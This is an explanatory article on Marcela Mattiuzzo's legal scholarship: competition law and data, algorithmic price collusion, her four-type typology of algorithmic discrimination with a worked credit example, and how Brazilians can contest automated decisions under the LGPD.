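# Marcela Mattiuzzo on algorithmic discrimination and Brazil's AI regulation

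## Mattiuzzo's career and her work on competition and digital platforms

Marcela Mattiuzzo is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who works on competition law, data protection and discrimination by algorithms. She is a partner at VMCA Advogados, a law firm in São Paulo. Much of her writing deals with the difficulty of supervising companies and public bodies that use software to sort people and set prices, because the authorities often cannot see how the software works.

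She came to the subject from competition law. From January 2015 to July 2016 she was adviser and chief of staff to the president of Cade, Brazil's competition authority, which reviews mergers and punishes cartels and abuses of market power. Chambers and Partners' *Marcela Mattiuzzo* (2024), a directory profile whose text she supplied, mentions her part in Cade's guidelines on leniency, compliance programmes, settlements and mergers between competitors. Competition Policy International's *Marcela Mattiuzzo* records that she was then a visiting researcher at Yale Law School. She joined VMCA at its launch in January 2017 and has led its data protection and technology practice since 2019. She holds a master's degree in constitutional law from the University of São Paulo, where she wrote her dissertation on algorithmic discrimination and was a doctoral candidate in 2024. An undated directory entry,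 *Marcela Mattiuzzo*, lists her as coordinator of the university's research group on competition and the digital economy and as a teacher at IDP, a Brazilian law school. She has sat on the board of Ibrac, the Brazilian institute for the study of competition, consumer affairs and international trade, and spoke for it in the Senate in October 2023 about Brazil's AI bill. She was still at VMCA in 2026, when Chambers and Partners' *VMCA Advogados* (2026) ranked her among Brazil's competition lawyers.

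One line of the 2024 profile matters for anyone weighing her views on platforms: it lists Facebook among the clients she advises.

A few terms recur throughout her work. In *Algorithms and Big Data*, Mattiuzzo (2019) defines an algorithm as a set of rules that turns inputs into outputs by a certain process. Scoring means using such rules to give a person a number, such as an estimate of how likely they are to repay a loan. If a lender refuses the loan because of that number and no human judges the case, the refusal is an automated decision. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD (Law 13.709 of 2018), regulates the use of personal data, including in automated decisions, and the data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces it.

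Cade has to decide whether a company's conduct or a merger harms competition, and Mattiuzzo's articles on data and algorithms address several questions it must answer to do so.

### When data give market power

Before an authority can find that a company dominates a market, it has to define that market. In *Propaganda Online e privacidade* (2014), an article on online advertising and privacy written when she was a law student, Mattiuzzo disputed most economists' description of search engines and social networks as two-sided markets. In a two-sided market, a platform brings together two groups of customers who need each other. Credit cards are the standard example. Shoppers want a card only if shops accept it, and shops accept it only if enough shoppers carry it. The card company therefore has to attract both groups at once and decide how to divide the price between them, as well as how much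 to charge in total. Often one group pays little or nothing and the other covers the cost.

Mattiuzzo disputes the usual account of Google's users and advertisers as two groups that need each other. She argues that advertisers want users, but users come to platforms for search results, messages or contact with friends, and would come even without advertisements. A platform could charge its users instead, as Netflix did. She considers the reply that people go online to shop and so value the advertising. An early study by Rose and Levinson gave this some support, as about 40% of the searches in it were for something other than information. Mattiuzzo prefers a later and much larger study by Jansen, Booth and Spink, which classed more than 80% of searches as informational. She accepts that users of specialised shopping search engines do want advertisements, and puts those sites in a separate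 market.

She replaces the two-sided model with a proposal by the economist Giacomo Luchetta, who splits the business into two ordinary markets. In the upstream market, users hand over personal data and receive services in return. In the downstream market, the platform sells advertising space, which it can target at particular people using that data. Personal data are the raw material that connects the two markets, hence her phrase "retail of personal data". In this model, the user is a supplier rather than a customer whom the platform serves at a loss.

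Mattiuzzo argues that a competition authority should define the market by which companies sell advertising space targeted with personal data, not by which services users see as substitutes. In her view, Google (search), Facebook and LinkedIn (social networks) and Hotmail (email) therefore belong to the same market, and a merger between a search engine and a social network is a merger between competitors. Amazon falls outside this market, despite its detailed customer profiles, because it makes most of its money from selling goods and its users may welcome advertisements for them.

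Supporters of the two-sided model have a good reply, which Mattiuzzo reports in a footnote. Evans and Schmalensee agree that advertising can put users off, and call this a negative network effect between the two groups. A platform that shows more advertisements earns more from each user but may lose users, so it must still balance the two groups, as the model describes. Her own definition also has a weakness, because an authority that ignores whether users can switch may overlook a merger that leaves advertisers with plenty of choice but users with a single social network. That harm would appear in the upstream market she identifies, but her test for defining the market gives it no weight.

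She is more cautious about whether data keep new competitors out. Established platforms gathered their data over the years at little extra cost, as a by-product of running their sites, while a newcomer has to pay for the same information. The economist George Stigler defined a barrier to entry as a cost that falls on entrants but not on incumbents. Her test case is Bing, the search engine Microsoft launched in 2009 and had spent about $11 billion on by 2013. Mattiuzzo thinks a lack of data is probably not why Bing failed to threaten Google, since Microsoft did eventually build a comparable product and gain some share of searches. But she notes that Microsoft may have drawn the data it needed from its Internet Explorer browser, in which case Bing's progress would show only that a very large company can get around the barrier. She also cites Chiou and Tucker, who found that large stores of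 data affect competition between search engines less than people assume. She leaves the question open because settling it would require a close look at the search algorithms, which the companies keep secret.

### When a loss of privacy is a competition problem

If users pay with their data, a platform that takes more data for the same service has in effect raised its price. In the 2014 article, Mattiuzzo describes two options for the state. It can accept that privacy has partly become a product, which brings privacy within the reach of competition law, or it can insist that privacy is a fundamental right and keep Cade, the competition authority, out.

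She argues that the authority cannot wait for the state to choose, because companies and users are unlikely to stop exchanging data for services, and cases in which privacy is already part of the market need an answer now. She also sees no insurmountable obstacle to giving competition authorities limited power over privacy. The usual objection is that competition law exists to protect economic efficiency and that privacy is a separate matter. Mattiuzzo follows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that efficiency is not a value in itself, and adds that competition law does not protect efficiency for its own sake either.

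She does not give officials at Cade a test for deciding how much loss of privacy is too much, or how to weigh it against a better service. She also concedes that privacy is hard to treat as a currency in Brazil, where the law does not let people give up certain aspects of it even if they wish to.

Jacqueline Salmen Raffoul (2025) defends the narrower view in *A proteção indireta da privacidade digital em atos de concentração*. Raffoul examines Cade's few merger cases involving personal data and argues that privacy is not the main aim of competition law, which protects it only indirectly. On that view, Cade would presumably have no reason to intervene in a merger that harmed only privacy, whereas under the 2014 article's approach it could at least consider the harm. Practice has stayed closer to Raffoul's view. By 2019 Mattiuzzo herself described competition law as admitting few concerns beyond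 efficiency and harm to consumers in a narrow sense. She returned to the purposes of competition law in a chapter written with Anna Binotto for a book on data and markets from the consumer organisation Idec.

### When pricing algorithms amount to collusion

A cartel is an agreement between competitors, and software can set prices without anyone agreeing to anything. Mattiuzzo works through four situations, which she takes from a 2017 paper by the law firm Freshfields:

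- Competitors agree on prices as in any other cartel, and use software to carry out the agreement and watch for cheating. The American case against David Topkins (2015) was of this kind.
- Several competitors use the same supplier's pricing system. Because one system sets all their prices, the market tends towards collusion. The nearest real example she knows is the European Eturas case of 2016.
- Each company runs its own learning software, and the programs find out by trial that keeping prices high together pays best. No person suggested it, so any "agreement" is between machines.
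- Prices are so visible that programs adjust to one another second by second. Customers may end up paying more than they would in a competitive market, although no collusion has occurred, open or tacit. Mattiuzzo sees a hint of this in the German competition authority's inquiry into Lufthansa, which answered complaints about its fares by saying that it did not control its pricing algorithms.

Ordinary cartel law covers the Topkins case, since people made the agreement and the software only carried it out, but it is harder to apply when nobody has agreed. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2017 that companies remain responsible for what their programs do. Mattiuzzo points out that this position is easier to maintain in the EU, where cartels are not crimes, than in Brazil or the United States, where individuals can face prosecution. Cartel law usually requires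 that the accused at least knew of the scheme, or was so senior that it could not have gone ahead without their consent. An engineer who wrote one part of a large system, and did not design or control the rest, may meet neither condition.

Mattiuzzo concludes that it would be "ill advised" to punish companies whose programs arrive at high prices on their own. In other industries, she argues, the law does not punish companies that merely watch one another and keep prices high, so it should not punish the same result just because software produced it. She allows an exception if tacit collusion by algorithm turns out to have features that are still unknown.

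Andrea Parziale (2020) wants to go further. Article 101 of the EU treaty, which is usually used against cartels, requires some form of agreement or concerted practice. He proposes using Article 102 instead, which forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and treating the companies as holding that position collectively. He also considers whether private lawsuits could help. His approach avoids the need to prove an agreement, but it does not resolve the problem of consistency, because someone still has to explain why high prices that the law tolerates among human managers become an abuse when software sets them. The best explanation would be that software keeps prices up in markets where people could not, because there are too many sellers or prices change too quickly. That claim is empirical, and Mattiuzzo's exception allows for it.

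### What an authority needs to know about an algorithm

In 2014 Mattiuzzo could not reach a firm conclusion about Bing because search algorithms were secret. Five years later she asked how much of an algorithm companies should have to reveal, and warned that full disclosure could damage competition. A company's model may be what sets it apart from its rivals. Equivant, an American company that sells software for estimating whether offenders will commit further crimes, defended its secrecy by saying that the algorithms were central to its business. Disclosure can also help a cartel, because competitors who can read each other's pricing rules can more easily move their prices together.

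Mattiuzzo therefore separates explaining a result from publishing the code. She compares the code to a medical scan, which patients usually cannot read and need a doctor to explain. Where even an explanation would reveal too much to the public, she suggests confidential audits by independent experts or a regulator. The LGPD already provides for a report on the impact of data processing, and she thinks authorities could adapt it for this purpose.

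Platforms may object even to disclosures that fall far short of publishing their code. Mattiuzzo describes their likely argument that telling users which categories they fall into, and how the platform forms those categories, could give competitors the company's "Coca Cola formula". A confidential audit answers most of that objection, but it depends on what the company chooses to show the auditors. In a pricing case, the authority would need more than an account of how the program reached one price. It would want to see how the program responds when a rival cuts its prices, since cartels use quick retaliation to deter members from undercutting each other.

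Cade may also use its own algorithms, for instance to look for signs of cartels in large datasets. Mattiuzzo and Machado (2022), in *Algorithmic Governance in Computational Antitrust*, warn that such tools could breach constitutional and public law limits on the state, including due process, equity and the protection of personal data. They look for safeguards in the literature on governing algorithms. With these safeguards, a company under investigation could hold Cade's software to many of the same standards that Cade applies to the company's software.

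### Platform regulation and the digital markets bills

Cartel and abuse cases begin after the harm has started. Several jurisdictions have added ex ante regulation, meaning rules that bind the largest platforms in advance. Mattiuzzo's articles of 2014, 2019 and 2022 predate Brazil's bills on the subject, but two of them contain a general view of when and how to intervene. In 2014 she urged authorities to act early, because the longer they put off the debate about personal data, the more settled companies' preferences become and the harder they are to change. In 2019 she put more weight on side effects, noting that a rule that solves one problem may weaken the incentives on which another policy depends, though she added that equality can often matter more than incentives to innovate. She does not say in either article whether a regulator should impose special duties on the largest platforms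 before it has proved an infringement, which is the question the bills address.

An early proposal, PL 2768/2022, would have made the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, responsible for digital platforms. The government's bill, PL 4675/2025, sent to Congress in September 2025, would give the task to Cade. The Chamber of Deputies passed an amended version on 3 December 2026, and it now goes to the Senate. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the bill would create a new department within Cade to prepare cases against companies "of systemic relevance" and gather the evidence for special obligations. Cade's tribunal would keep the final decision, and its existing general department would continue to review mergers. Andrade (2026), in *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*,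 reports that practically all the big technology companies could qualify under the bill's criteria.

The government wants to stop platforms from using their presence in many linked businesses, such as online shopping, payments, advertising and phone operating systems, to hold back competitors. Mattiuzzo's 2014 article had a narrower focus on the advertising market and left out online shopping.

Cade had set out the case for new rules in answers to the finance ministry, saying that some jurisdictions now think action after the fact may no longer keep digital markets open to challengers. The International Bar Association's *Brazilian antitrust authority (CADE) may become a regulator for digital markets* points to strong network effects, markets that tip towards one company and high barriers to entry. By contrast, *Excesso de Intervenção Digital*, an International Center for Law & Economics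 paper by Manne, Oliveira Neto and Auer (2026), calls the bill a premature turn to ex ante regulation.

The Chamber rejected several amendments to the bill, according to Câmara dos Deputados. Bia Kicis wanted Cade to designate a company only after a final ruling that it had broken competition law, which would have removed most of what makes the bill preventive. Adriana Ventura wanted a closed list of obligations, so that Cade could not create new ones. Lucas Redecker wanted Congress to have the final say on each designation. The left-wing party Psol tried to stop companies from charging for interoperability, which lets rival services exchange data with theirs. The text that reaches the Senate therefore allows Cade to act before any conviction and to impose duties that the law does not name.

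## How to tell whether an algorithmic decision discriminates

A lender that refuses every applicant from a poor district turns away people who would have repaid. In *Discriminação Algorítmica*, Mendes and Mattiuzzo (2019) ask when such a decision counts as discrimination. Laura Schertel Mendes teaches civil law at the University of Brasília and writes on data protection. She and Mattiuzzo define algorithmic discrimination and divide it into four types.

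### Judging people by their group

Mendes and Mattiuzzo concentrate on discrimination in which someone judges a person by the characteristics of a group and ignores the person's own. People often use the word differently, to mean excluding someone because of a trait that person has, as when an employer rejects a candidate who did not attend a leading university. Mendes and Mattiuzzo build on the work of the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps, and the German jurist Gabriele Britz.

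Schauer separates sound generalisations from unsound ones. A generalisation can be sound because it holds for everyone in a group ("all humans are mortal") or for most of them. It can also be sound when it holds for only a minority. "Bulldogs have bad hips" means that bulldogs have hip trouble more often than dogs in general, even if most of them don't have it. An unsound generalisation meets none of these conditions. People born under Aries are no more impulsive than anyone else, and the 19th-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso was wrong to think that long arms and an asymmetrical skull are signs of a criminal.

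In ordinary speech, both kinds of generalisation can sound prejudiced when they concern people. Schauer traces this to the belief that everyone deserves to be treated as an individual. Mendes and Mattiuzzo answer that no legal system could work that way. Some 15-year-olds would vote responsibly and some drivers are safe above the speed limit, but the law applies the same voting age and speed limit to everyone. So treating someone as a member of a group cannot be wrong in itself.

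Arrow and Phelps explained why people discriminate even when they have no hostility towards a group. Statistical discrimination means judging an individual by the known or supposed average of a group, because the individual trait is hard to observe. An employer cannot see how committed a candidate will be in five years. If he believes that women more often have to choose between work and family, he may prefer men without knowing anything about the woman in front of him. He uses sex, which is easy to observe, as a proxy for future commitment. Economists distinguish this from the "taste" for discrimination that Gary Becker described, where the employer dislikes the group. The economic theory covers whether the shortcut is rational, but not whether it is fair.

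The shortcut can also help create the difference it relies on. Women have done more of the child-rearing and housework partly because employers gave them fewer opportunities, and an employer who cites that pattern as a reason to hire men helps perpetuate it. Mendes and Mattiuzzo call such a characteristic endogenous. An exogenous characteristic is a group difference that the treatment does not produce. In their example, young men pay more for car insurance than young women because they have more accidents, but the higher premium does not cause those accidents. Discrimination based on an endogenous characteristic can also be economically inefficient. If employers dropped the assumption, they might hire more qualified women, and everyone could be better off.

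The authors then define algorithmic discrimination to include both algorithms that rely on unsound statistics and algorithms that use sound statistics but treat a person only as a member of a group. They include the second kind because a classification can be right about the group and still, in some cases, be unfair to the people in it. It is hard to say which cases are unfair, because the authors have already accepted rules such as voting ages and speed limits.

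### Four questions about a decision

Someone examining a decision can ask about each of the four types in order, though more than one may apply.

**Is there an error in the data or the code?** The first type covers data that was collected wrongly and programs that miscount or overlook some of it. Such mistakes are common in credit scoring. Mendes and Mattiuzzo cite a report to Congress in which the US Federal Trade Commission put the error rate in credit reports at 10% to 21%, depending on the kind of error. Some of these errors make no difference to the result, so the figure is not the share of people whom lenders wrongly refused. But a mistake that puts someone in the wrong risk category can cost that person a good deal of money.

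**Has a correct generalisation misjudged an atypical person?** In this case, the data and the program are both sound. Drawing on Britz, the authors point out that risk assessments often use features with no obvious connection to the risk, such as a customer's address, because experience shows that the feature and the risk tend to occur together. A model with no other information about an applicant will treat a well-paid resident of a poor district as poor. The authors call this discrimination by generalisation. It harms people who do not fit the pattern, but the authors accept that any use of probability involves some of it.

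**Does the decision use sensitive information, or a proxy for it?** For example, a lender might lower credit scores because of religion, which Brazil's credit information law forbids. To count such a decision as discriminatory, the authors also require either that the characteristic be endogenous or that the classification single out a group that has historically suffered discrimination. Preferring men for a job fits both descriptions. Charging young men more for car insurance fits neither, so the authors do not consider it discriminatory, even though sex may be a sensitive characteristic.

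This third type harms everyone in the group, including people the model describes accurately. Mendes and Mattiuzzo consider it one of the most perverse kinds because it automates a disadvantage the group already has and makes it harder to escape. They also stress that traits such as nationality and sex are central to a person's identity, and they treat these traits as fixed.

**Does the decision penalise or unduly restrict the exercise of a right?** The fourth type of discrimination need not involve sensitive information. It depends on how closely the information is connected with a right and how badly the decision affects that right. In Germany, credit bureaus lowered the scores of people who asked to see them, because the bureaus had inferred from statistics that people who check their records often are more likely to default. But these customers were only using their legal right of access,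 and the practice gave anyone who knew about it good reason not to use that right. Germany responded by amending its data protection law so that exercising such rights could not count against a person.

Schauer would call the problem in this last type exclusion, and he changes the insurance example to show why. Charging young men more than young women would be harder to defend for health insurance than for car insurance, because health insurance helps people exercise their right to health. This would be true even though young men are not a historically disadvantaged group.

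### A worked credit example

The following figures are invented and do not come from the article. Suppose 1,000 people from a poor district apply for loans, and 200 of them would default. The lender earns 10 reais on each loan that is repaid and loses 100 on each default. If it knows only the applicants' addresses, it must treat them all alike, and lending to everyone would earn 8,000 reais and lose 20,000. Refusing everyone is therefore rational in Arrow and Phelps's sense, but it turns away 800 people who would have repaid. The generalisation resembles the one about bulldogs, because most residents would repay and the district is a poor risk only in comparison with others.

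Suppose the lender also looks at income, which splits the applicants into two groups of 500. In the higher-income group 20 would default, compared with 180 in the lower-income group. Lending to the first group earns 4,800 reais and loses 2,000, for a profit of 2,800. Lending to the second would earn 3,200 and lose 18,000. The lender therefore accepts the first group and refuses the second, which cuts the number of wrong refusals from 800 to 320.

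Nothing in the example so far points to an error in data or code. If the lender already had the incomes on file but its program had failed to read them, the 480 additional wrong refusals would result from a fault of the first type. If the lender had never collected the incomes, the refusals would belong to the second type. Even with the better model, 64% of the people refused would have repaid, so more information reduces this kind of harm but does not end it.

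Race could move the case to the third type. If most residents of the district are Black and most people in the rest of the city are white, a rule based on address falls mainly on Black applicants, although the lender never asks about race. Black Brazilians are a historically discriminated-against group, so the authors' second condition is met if address stands in for race. The characteristic may also be endogenous. Residents who cannot borrow will find it harder to start businesses and build credit records, so they may look riskier the next time they apply. Using income instead of address might not solve the problem, since income can also correlate with race.

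A lender that does not record race cannot check this directly, but it can compare areas. *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring* (2020) tested a Brazilian credit model without knowing any individual's race. It grouped people by area and used measures of classification parity to compare how the model performed for each group. Combined with census data on who lives where, differences between the groups can reveal racial bias. The paper describes its result as the first documented case of racial bias in machine-learning credit scoring in Brazil. The lender in the example could use this kind of comparison to see whether its wrong refusals are concentrated in mainly Black districts, though it could not tell how many Black applicants it had wrongly refused, because where people live is only an approximate guide to their race.

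### Where the types are hard to apply

The second type is too broad to work as a legal test. Every statistical model misjudges some people, as Mendes and Mattiuzzo acknowledge, so on a literal reading every lender that uses one discriminates. A court would need a standard for separating avoidable mistakes from unavoidable ones, which the article does not set. In the credit example, the obvious question is whether the lender could have obtained the incomes at a reasonable cost.

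The fourth type also lacks a clear threshold. A decision is likely to be discriminatory if it affects a right too severely, but the authors don't say how severe is too severe. The German case is easy because the bureaus penalised people for exercising a right. It is harder to classify a lender's refusal to lend to someone who needs the money for medical treatment. The refusal affects the person's health, but the lender has not used any information about the exercise of a right.

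It is also unclear which type covers decisions based on accurate data that record past discrimination. If a company trains a program to look for candidates who resemble its current staff, and most of its staff are men, the program will favor men even if the data don't include anyone's sex. The data are accurate, and no single item need be sensitive. Mattiuzzo's dissertation, *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019), makes this a separate type, "discrimination by reproduction", one of five. It also moves the test of endogenous traits and historical discrimination to the type concerned with rights, and says that endogenous traits make discrimination more likely, whereas the joint article says they always lead to it. The dissertation's wording is easier to defend, because a decision may strongly affect the difference it relies on in one market and have a negligible effect in another.

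The car insurance example is legally disputable. In the Test-Achats case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, with effect from December 2012. EU legislation had made equal premiums the general rule, and the court held that an exemption with no time limit worked against that aim. Its decision did not depend on whether the accident statistics were wrong, or on which sex had suffered more discrimination in the past. The ruling does not bind Brazil or refute the article's point that higher premiums do not cause accidents, but it shows that a legal system can prohibit pricing by sex whichever sex pays more. The article's own position is also not entirely clear, since it elsewhere names insurance as a field where companies use sex and nationality in discriminatory ways.

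### Starting from racism

Other Brazilian researchers begin with the people harmed. In *Constituição, discriminação e o ambiente digital*, Corbo (2025) takes his definition from Brazil's constitution and from human rights treaties that have constitutional rank there. He defines discrimination as something that impairs the equal enjoyment of rights for people who belong to a vulnerable group. It is direct when a rule names the group and indirect when an apparently neutral rule puts the group at a particular disadvantage. He rejects the older habit among lawyers of calling any legal distinction "discrimination".

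The two approaches can give different answers. People who ask to see their credit scores are not a vulnerable group, so the German bureaus' practice would not be discrimination in Corbo's sense unless it hit such a group especially hard. The same is true of random errors in credit files and of the treatment of the well-paid resident of a poor district. Mendes and Mattiuzzo's definition covers all three cases. Corbo's can cover a neutral rule because of its effects, without first requiring proof that the data used is sensitive or a proxy for something sensitive. It also allows a defence that the article's third type does not. Under the Inter-American convention against racism, a neutral criterion is not indirect discrimination if it has a reasonable and legitimate aim or justification. A lender could argue that limiting defaults is such an aim, and the dispute would then be about whether it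 needed to use addresses to achieve it.

Corbo notes that facial recognition systems make more mistakes with Black people because their training data favour white faces. In the four-part typology, this looks like the first type, a fault in the data, but Corbo calls it algorithmic racism. He also explains why accurate data can be just as harmful, using an example from the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis. If women earn less than men and a company sets salaries with a program trained on correct salary records, the program will carry the gap forward.

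Sorting cases by cause naturally leads to technical repairs, such as better data or an extra variable. Researchers who see racism as part of the structure of society doubt that these are enough. Machado and Ferreira Júnior start from this structural view in *Racismo algorítmico e sociedade de plataformas*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Racial Discrimination in Brazil*, a collection edited by Silva and Silva (2024), the lawyer Horrara Moreira argues that Brazil's courts and regulators do not seem able to stop systems that harm Black people, even when someone has proved algorithmic racism. She calls for bans on AI technologies that generate discrimination, as well as impact assessments and full compensation. Her argument is strongest for uses such as police facial recognition, where a more accurate system could still expose Black people to more surveillance. It is weaker for credit, where,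 as in the worked example, better information can help many of the people a crude rule shuts out.

*Algorithmic discrimination in the credit domain* (Garcia, Garcia and Rigobon, 2023) reviewed research on credit and found that most of it focused on biased datasets and direct discrimination, with much less attention to structural discrimination. The third type in Mendes and Mattiuzzo's article addresses part of structural discrimination, through proxies and endogenous traits, but the article offers no method for measuring either.

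### How later scholars used the typology

Brazilian legal scholars have used the four types mainly to organise the subject. Henriques and Sampaio (2021), in *Discriminação Algorítmica e Inclusão em Sistemas de Inteligência Artificial*, list them in a study of children's rights online. They rename the second type discrimination by "incorrect generalisation", which obscures its main point, that a correct generalisation can still be wrong about a particular child. They put more weight on inequality and power, arguing that discrimination in childhood can affect people for longer and while they are still learning how the world works.

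Sainz, Gabardo and Ongaratto (2024), in *Discriminação algorítmica no Brasil*, call the typology innovative and say that scholars still have not agreed on a classification. They reviewed 36 Brazilian publications, concentrated in human rights and administrative law, and found that many discuss similar cases and problems. Researchers may therefore not have tested the four types widely on Brazilian evidence.

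Sainz and colleagues change the types as they restate them. They extend the first to samples that leave out or undercount social groups, so the facial recognition case fits it more clearly. They describe the fourth as any negative impact of an algorithm's result on a person's rights, which makes its lack of a threshold a bigger problem. Their most useful change is to the third type. Mendes and Mattiuzzo worry about algorithms that use sensitive information, and Sainz and colleagues add that ignoring this information can also discriminate when a fair result depends on it. The lender in the worked example, for instance, could delete every record of race and still refuse mainly Black applicants because of their addresses, and the deletion would make the pattern harder to find.

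## How a person can contest an automated decision in Brazil

If a lender refuses credit to a well-paid woman because she lives in a poor district, Brazil's data protection law (LGPD) gives her several ways to contest the refusal. Mattiuzzo examined them in her 2019 dissertation, before the law came into force, and found that most left important questions open.

### What she can ask the lender

Article 6, IX of the LGPD forbids processing personal data for "illicit or abusive" discriminatory purposes. The qualifier implies that some discrimination is lawful, and courts have to decide which. The word "purposes" is a bigger obstacle, because a lender that uses addresses usually just wants to avoid defaults. Mattiuzzo points out that algorithms often discriminate without anyone intending it. The ban will not cover many of these cases unless courts accept that a purpose can be abusive without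 intent to discriminate. She also wants sanctions to apply to whoever is really responsible. A company may not know the biases of a system it bought, and the developer may not control how the system behaves in a setting it was not designed for.

Article 20 is more practical because it lets a person request review of a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects their interests, including decisions that define their credit profile. Before asking for review, it would help the woman to use paragraph 1, which obliges the lender to give clear and adequate information about its criteria and procedures. Lawyers often call this a right to explanation, as Monteiro (2021) does in *Desafios para a efetivação do direito à explicação*.

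The value of that information depends on what counts as an explanation. Mendes and Mattiuzzo borrow a test from Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who think an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases ended differently. An answer to the second question would help the refused applicant most, because if the lender admits that it would have accepted the same application from another district, she knows what to contest. A list of every variable in the model might count as "criteria" on a loose reading, but she would learn very little from it.

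The lender can withhold commercial or industrial secrets. If it does, paragraph 2 allows the ANPD to audit the processing for discriminatory aspects, but the applicant cannot force an audit. Because the paragraph applies only when a company refuses information on grounds of secrecy, a lender that gives a vague answer without mentioning secrecy may avoid this kind of audit. The ANPD would then have to rely on its general powers of inspection. *Trade secrets, personal data protection, and artificial intelligence* (Fujimoto, 2023) studies this conflict between secrecy and the rights to explanation and review.

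Article 21 forbids using data about how people exercise their rights to harm them, so the lender may not penalize her for her request. This would rule out the German credit bureaus' practice of lowering the scores of people who asked to see them. If the lender's answer does not satisfy her, she can petition the ANPD or go to court.

### How the human reviewer disappeared

Article 20, as Congress first passed it in 2018, required a natural person to carry out the review. On 28 December 2018 the government removed that requirement by Executive Order 869, which took effect at once but would lapse unless Congress confirmed it. Mattiuzzo read the order as also deleting the paragraphs on criteria and audits.

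Congress kept those two paragraphs when it turned the order into Law 13.853 of 2019. It also tried to restore the requirement for a human reviewer in a new paragraph 3, which would have let the ANPD adjust the requirement to the size of the company and the amount of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed paragraph 3, arguing that it would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. Congress voted on the veto on 2 October 2019 and did not overturn it.

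Article 20 therefore still gives a right to review, but a company may use software to carry it out. If the lender runs the same program on the same address, it will get the same answer. A human reviewer could correct the mistake, and so could a program that took the applicant's income into account. But Article 20 does not require the reviewer, human or not, to consider anything new. The applicant may have a better chance if she first uses her separate right under the LGPD to correct incomplete data and then asks for the review.

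Even when the law still required human review, Mattiuzzo thought it was unclear what the reviewer had to do and whether an authority would check the review or take the company's word for it. The ANPD consulted the public on automated decisions and their review in late 2024 and early 2025. In a student monograph from April 2026, Vilela (2026) still complained of a lack of specific rules and called for qualified human review.

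### Extra rights for credit applicants

People who contest a credit score can also use the Credit Information Act (Law 12.414 of 2011), which is older than the LGPD. It gives them the right to know the main criteria behind a risk assessment and to request review of a decision made exclusively by automated means. Credit databases may not hold information unrelated to credit risk, which the Act calls "excessive", or sensitive information such as ethnic origin, health or religious belief.

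Mattiuzzo gives particular weight to a ruling by the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law. The court held that credit scoring is lawful and does not require the consumer's consent. But if the consumer asks, companies must disclose their sources and the personal information they considered. They may also owe damages if they use sensitive or excessive information, or if wrong or outdated data lead to a refusal of credit. Liability is strict and shared, so the consumer does not have to prove fault and can seek damages from the lender as well as the credit bureau.

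This is a strong remedy for someone whose file contains an error. It helps the woman in the poor district much less, because her address is correct. She would have to argue that her address is excessive information, and the lender could reply that addresses help predict defaults.

It can also be hard to find out what a bureau knows. Mattiuzzo cites a study by ITS Rio, a Brazilian non-profit, which found that the services of two large bureaus, Serasa and Boa Vista, lacked transparency and that almost all the information came from third parties. When she wrote, people had to opt in before a bureau could keep a record of their payments, and only about five million of a possible hundred million had. In 2019 Congress changed the system so that people are included unless they opt out. That weakens their control over their data, but it could help the woman in the example, since a record of paid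 bills is more informative about her than her address.

Outside credit, the Consumer Protection Code gives people a right to equality when they buy goods and services. The national consumer authority, Senacon, relied on it in a case against the travel website Decolar.com, which had shown different prices and offers to Brazilian and foreign customers. The company cited exchange rates and differences between legal systems, but Senacon rejected these reasons. Mattiuzzo describes the case as Brazil's first against algorithmic price discrimination. The case also shows that a regulator can challenge an algorithm by comparing the prices it produces, without first proving what the programmers intended.

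### Whether the constitutional right to equality binds companies

If no statute covers her case, the woman could invoke the constitution's guarantee of equality. But constitutional rights traditionally protect people against the state, and her lender is a private company. Mattiuzzo compares how three countries deal with this problem.

In the United States, most constitutional rights bind only the state, with exceptions for private parties that are closely tied to it or do its work. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a company that owned an entire town could not stop a Jehovah's Witness from handing out leaflets there. But in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the court held that private nursing homes did not owe patients due process when deciding their level of care, even though the state regulated the homes and paid for most of the care. An ordinary credit bureau is much more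 like the nursing homes than the company town.

German courts apply constitutional rights indirectly, by using them to interpret private law. The leading case concerned Erich Lüth, who had called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan. A lower court found Lüth liable under the civil code, but the Constitutional Court ruled that judges had to interpret the code in a way that respected his freedom of speech. In 2018 the same court considered the case of a football fan whom a club had banned from stadiums across Germany. Mattiuzzo thinks that decision may have brought German law closer to applying constitutional rights directly.

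Brazil's Supreme Court generally applies fundamental rights directly, so a person can rely on the constitution against a company even if no statute covers the dispute. Paula Gorzoni studied 18 cases in which the court expressly discussed the question and found that it had applied these rights in 15.

A Brazilian could sue a lender on the basis of equality alone, but she might not win, because the judge would also have to consider private autonomy, which includes the lender's freedom to choose its customers. Many scholars give autonomy less weight when one side had no real choice. A lack of choice is often hard to establish online, where people accept terms they have not understood because they need the service. For these reasons, Mattiuzzo thinks more specific legislation is necessary.

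The United States looks less weak once Mattiuzzo brings in ordinary statutes. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a worker can challenge a neutral hiring practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, without proving intent. The employer may answer that the business needs the practice, and the worker may reply that a less harmful one would meet the same need. Barocas and Selbst, whom Mattiuzzo cites, consider this the best route against discriminatory data mining under Title VII, though they think the law needs reform. Brazil's ban on discriminatory "purposes" has no such sequence of proof. Germany applies the EU's data protection regulation, which entitles people to human intervention in many automated decisions, a safeguard that Brazil dropped.

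### When a human signs off on the result

Mattiuzzo tests Brazilian law on a system that Poland introduced in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. An official asked each person 24 questions, and the resulting profile determined what help they could receive. The third profile was for people with serious life problems or little apparent interest in working. It officially gave access to ten kinds of support, but 38% of labour offices offered none of the special programmes meant for this group.

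The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, found that officials differed in how they asked the questions and interpreted the answers. The form included a question about whether single parents had childcare, but not about whether they could arrange it if they found a job. Living far from workplaces also counted against people, although someone may live there because she has no job and cannot afford to live closer.

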